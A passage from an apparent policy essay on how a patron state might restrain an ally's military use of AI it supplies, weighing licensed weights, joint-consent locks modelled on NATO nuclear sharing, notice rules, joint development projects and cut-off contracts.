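An ally with hosted access depends on network cables and distant data centres. Gupta notes that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the 2026 war. An ally that expects to lose its connections on the first day of a war has a sound military reason to ask for the model's weights, even if it has no plan to defy anyone.

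*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a compromise for a model that several governments might build together. The project would send the weights only to licensed organisations in each country, and monitors would check that nobody copied the model or retrained it for dangerous uses. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that supplies uranium to power stations under supervision. An ally could keep using the model even if an enemy cut its communication cables. But in a serious quarrel the ally could also expel the monitors and keep the weights, much as Turkey closed American listening posts in 1975 and kept its American aircraft.

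Limiting an ally to defensive functions works better if the software can do nothing else. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use the benefits of AI in diplomacy, includes narrow models for particular tasks among the things a government could offer. A program that assigns interceptors to incoming missiles would be almost useless for finding a general's house, but a general-purpose model licensed only for defence could do both. Even the narrow program might make the ally bolder, because the ally would need less American protection.

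The same essay suggests offering models one to three generations old. This gives little leverage while downloadable models are so close behind the frontier, since an ally could get something similar for free. It would work better if developers stopped releasing their best models to the public, because an older private model might then be better than anything an ally could download.

A duty to give notice is useful only if it leaves the patron time to respond. Israel gave Washington a few minutes at most before it struck Doha. A useful rule would set a minimum period, perhaps 24 hours for any attack outside the territory where the ally is already fighting, with an exception for strikes on launchers that are about to fire. The ally could still go ahead over the patron's objection. The patron would also look like a partner in any attack it knew about and failed to stop, so some presidents would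 rather not be told.

Joint staffs give the patron warning of an ally's plans without relying on the ally to send a message. In June 2026, that kind of contact seems to have let Washington stop Israel's wider attack on Iran. But the ally can still plan its most sensitive attacks elsewhere, as Israel did with Doha. The patron also can't easily disown its officers on a joint staff, so a rival may blame it for whatever the joint headquarters does.

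Records are useful if somebody reads them before the attack. Suppose an ally opens 3,000 target files a month, and the patron would object to three of them. Software that flags 90% of the files that matter and 1% of the others would pick out about 33 files, 30 of them harmless, which one officer could read. Building software that catches 90% of the files that matter would be harder. In the story of the missile commander, the danger came from the rival's powerful ally, and a file about a house in a border town might not mention that ally. Past patrons have also failed to check. The Pentagon, for example, left some suspected misuse of American weapons unresolved for years.

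An agreement that expires lets the patron stop supplying the ally without publicly cutting it off. But the ally will know the date and may attack shortly before the service ends. If the agreement expires during a war, stopping the service would expose the ally's cities, so the patron will probably renew it. The German contract for Ukraine's terminals expires in April 2027, regardless of how the war is going.

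### NATO's nuclear bombs as a model

NATO has the longest experience with joint consent. The United States keeps nuclear bombs at bases in Europe, and Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands train their own pilots to drop them. American troops guard the bombs. An allied aircraft could drop one only if the American president released it and the ally's government ordered its pilots to fly, so either government could stop the attack. NATO members other than France discuss nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group, which the alliance created in 1966.

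The United States did not always have such firm control over the nuclear weapons it shared with allies. In December 1960, members of Congress visiting European bases found allied fighters on alert with American nuclear bombs attached, in one case with a single American soldier on guard. John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in 1962.

A hosted model could have a similar lock. The ally's officers might use it freely for most work, but it would release the coordinates of certain targets only after an officer from each country entered a code. Belfield describes a related idea for AI chips, which would start a large training run only after every party approved it by cryptographic signature. He compares this to giving each party a veto.

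The nuclear model fits AI badly in one respect, because armies would use AI far more often. No NATO pilot has ever dropped a nuclear bomb in war, whereas an army might use its software to find a hundred targets a day. An officer who had to approve each one would soon approve them all without reading. Joint consent would therefore have to cover only rare and dangerous attacks, such as those on senior commanders or in countries outside the war. That rule would have applied to the strike on the missile commander, provided that the air force used the patron's system to find him. Unlike Belgium, which has no other source of nuclear bombs, an air force could avoid the rule by using another AI model.

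Allies also tend to ask for an exception in emergencies. When Britain bought American Polaris missiles in 1962, it agreed to assign them to NATO except when "supreme national interests" were at stake. An ally that accepted joint consent for AI would want the same exception and would probably use it in the crises that worried the patron most.

### Giving allies a share in decisions

Allies might accept limits more readily if they helped to write them. West Germany offers some historical support. It gained a permanent place in the Nuclear Planning Group and in 1969 signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which committed it not to acquire nuclear weapons. But it also relied on American troops for its defence, so its say in NATO policy can have been only part of the reason it signed. France had received much less American help and tested its own bomb in 1960. By January 1963 inclusion had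 little to offer its president, Charles de Gaulle, and he turned down an American offer of Polaris missiles.

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) recalls the nuclear debates in discussing which allies should join an AI defence coalition. It recommends building on the cooperation between the American and British AI safety institutes, and warns against automatically admitting the rest of the Five Eyes. Members would study what hostile governments could do with advanced AI and develop countermeasures. The proposal deliberately leaves out how armed forces should use AI, so it would not directly restrain an ally's air force. It could, however, make limits easier to agree by giving allied governments a shared view of which uses are too dangerous. Even this small circle is fragile, since Washington asked developers in 2026 to withhold new models from British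 testers.

Belfield proposes a larger arrangement in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would develop frontier AI together. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the cost of development and got access according to how much they contributed. The allies have bargaining power because the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. They might start a rival project if Washington shut them out, but they would prefer to join the American one, partly because several of them depend on American protection.

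Belfield also argues that a joint project would frighten adversaries less, since one leader could not easily persuade the partners in secret to join a surprise attack. His paper is about who should build advanced AI and does not examine how to stop one partner from using it to start a war. Still, a country that had paid billions for its share would have more to lose from expulsion than one that had only bought a subscription.

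One objection is that partners who can restrain an ally can also restrain the United States. Belfield warns that voting or consensus could lead to gridlock, or to the United States losing a vote. During NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, allied governments reviewed sensitive targets, and the French president, Jacques Chirac, later took credit for sparing bridges in Belgrade. American commanders found the process slow. When the United States went to war in Afghanistan in 2001, it ran the campaign outside NATO, partly to avoid going through a similar process.

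Belfield therefore expects Washington to make the final decisions after notifying and consulting its partners, who could raise concerns or leave. This answers the objection but weakens the case for inclusion, because an ally that can only give advice has little more reason to accept limits than one that buys access today. The United States would probably have to accept some limits on its own use of AI to get real limits on its allies' use.

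### Why controls wear out

The controls that a patron can use at will give it the most power, but they also give allies the strongest reason to leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ally would lose 20 units of value without the patron's service, but a substitute would recover 8 of them. A cut-off would then leave the ally 12 units worse off, so the threat of one could stop any attack that the ally values at less than 12. If one cut-off persuades the ally to invest in its substitute until it recovers 16, the next threat could stop only attacks that the ally values at less than 4.

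An ally will make that investment only if it expects further cut-offs. A patron that seldom uses its power to cut off access, and only for reasons it announced beforehand, should therefore keep that power longer. Slowing Ukraine's terminals without explanation was close to the worst way to use it. Tucker and Lawrence (2026) reported in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* that NATO allies were looking for their own alternatives by December 1.

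Gupta suggests contracts that forbid suppliers to withdraw a service during a conflict and require them to disclose significant changes in a model's accuracy. Allies would have much less reason to leave, but the patron would lose its leverage when it might need it to stop an attack. A compromise contract would list the few acts that allow a cut-off, such as attacking a country outside the war, much as a conditional defence pact limits the wars in which an ally can expect help. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends agreeing in advance on what happens if someone breaks a deal, so that both sides can trust the deal.

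Washington would have to agree not to cut off the ally's access over oil prices or a trade dispute. A contract with the developer alone would not be enough, because the Commerce Department can order an American company to stop serving its customers, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Washington would have to sign too, and the ally would have to believe that the next president would honour the agreement.
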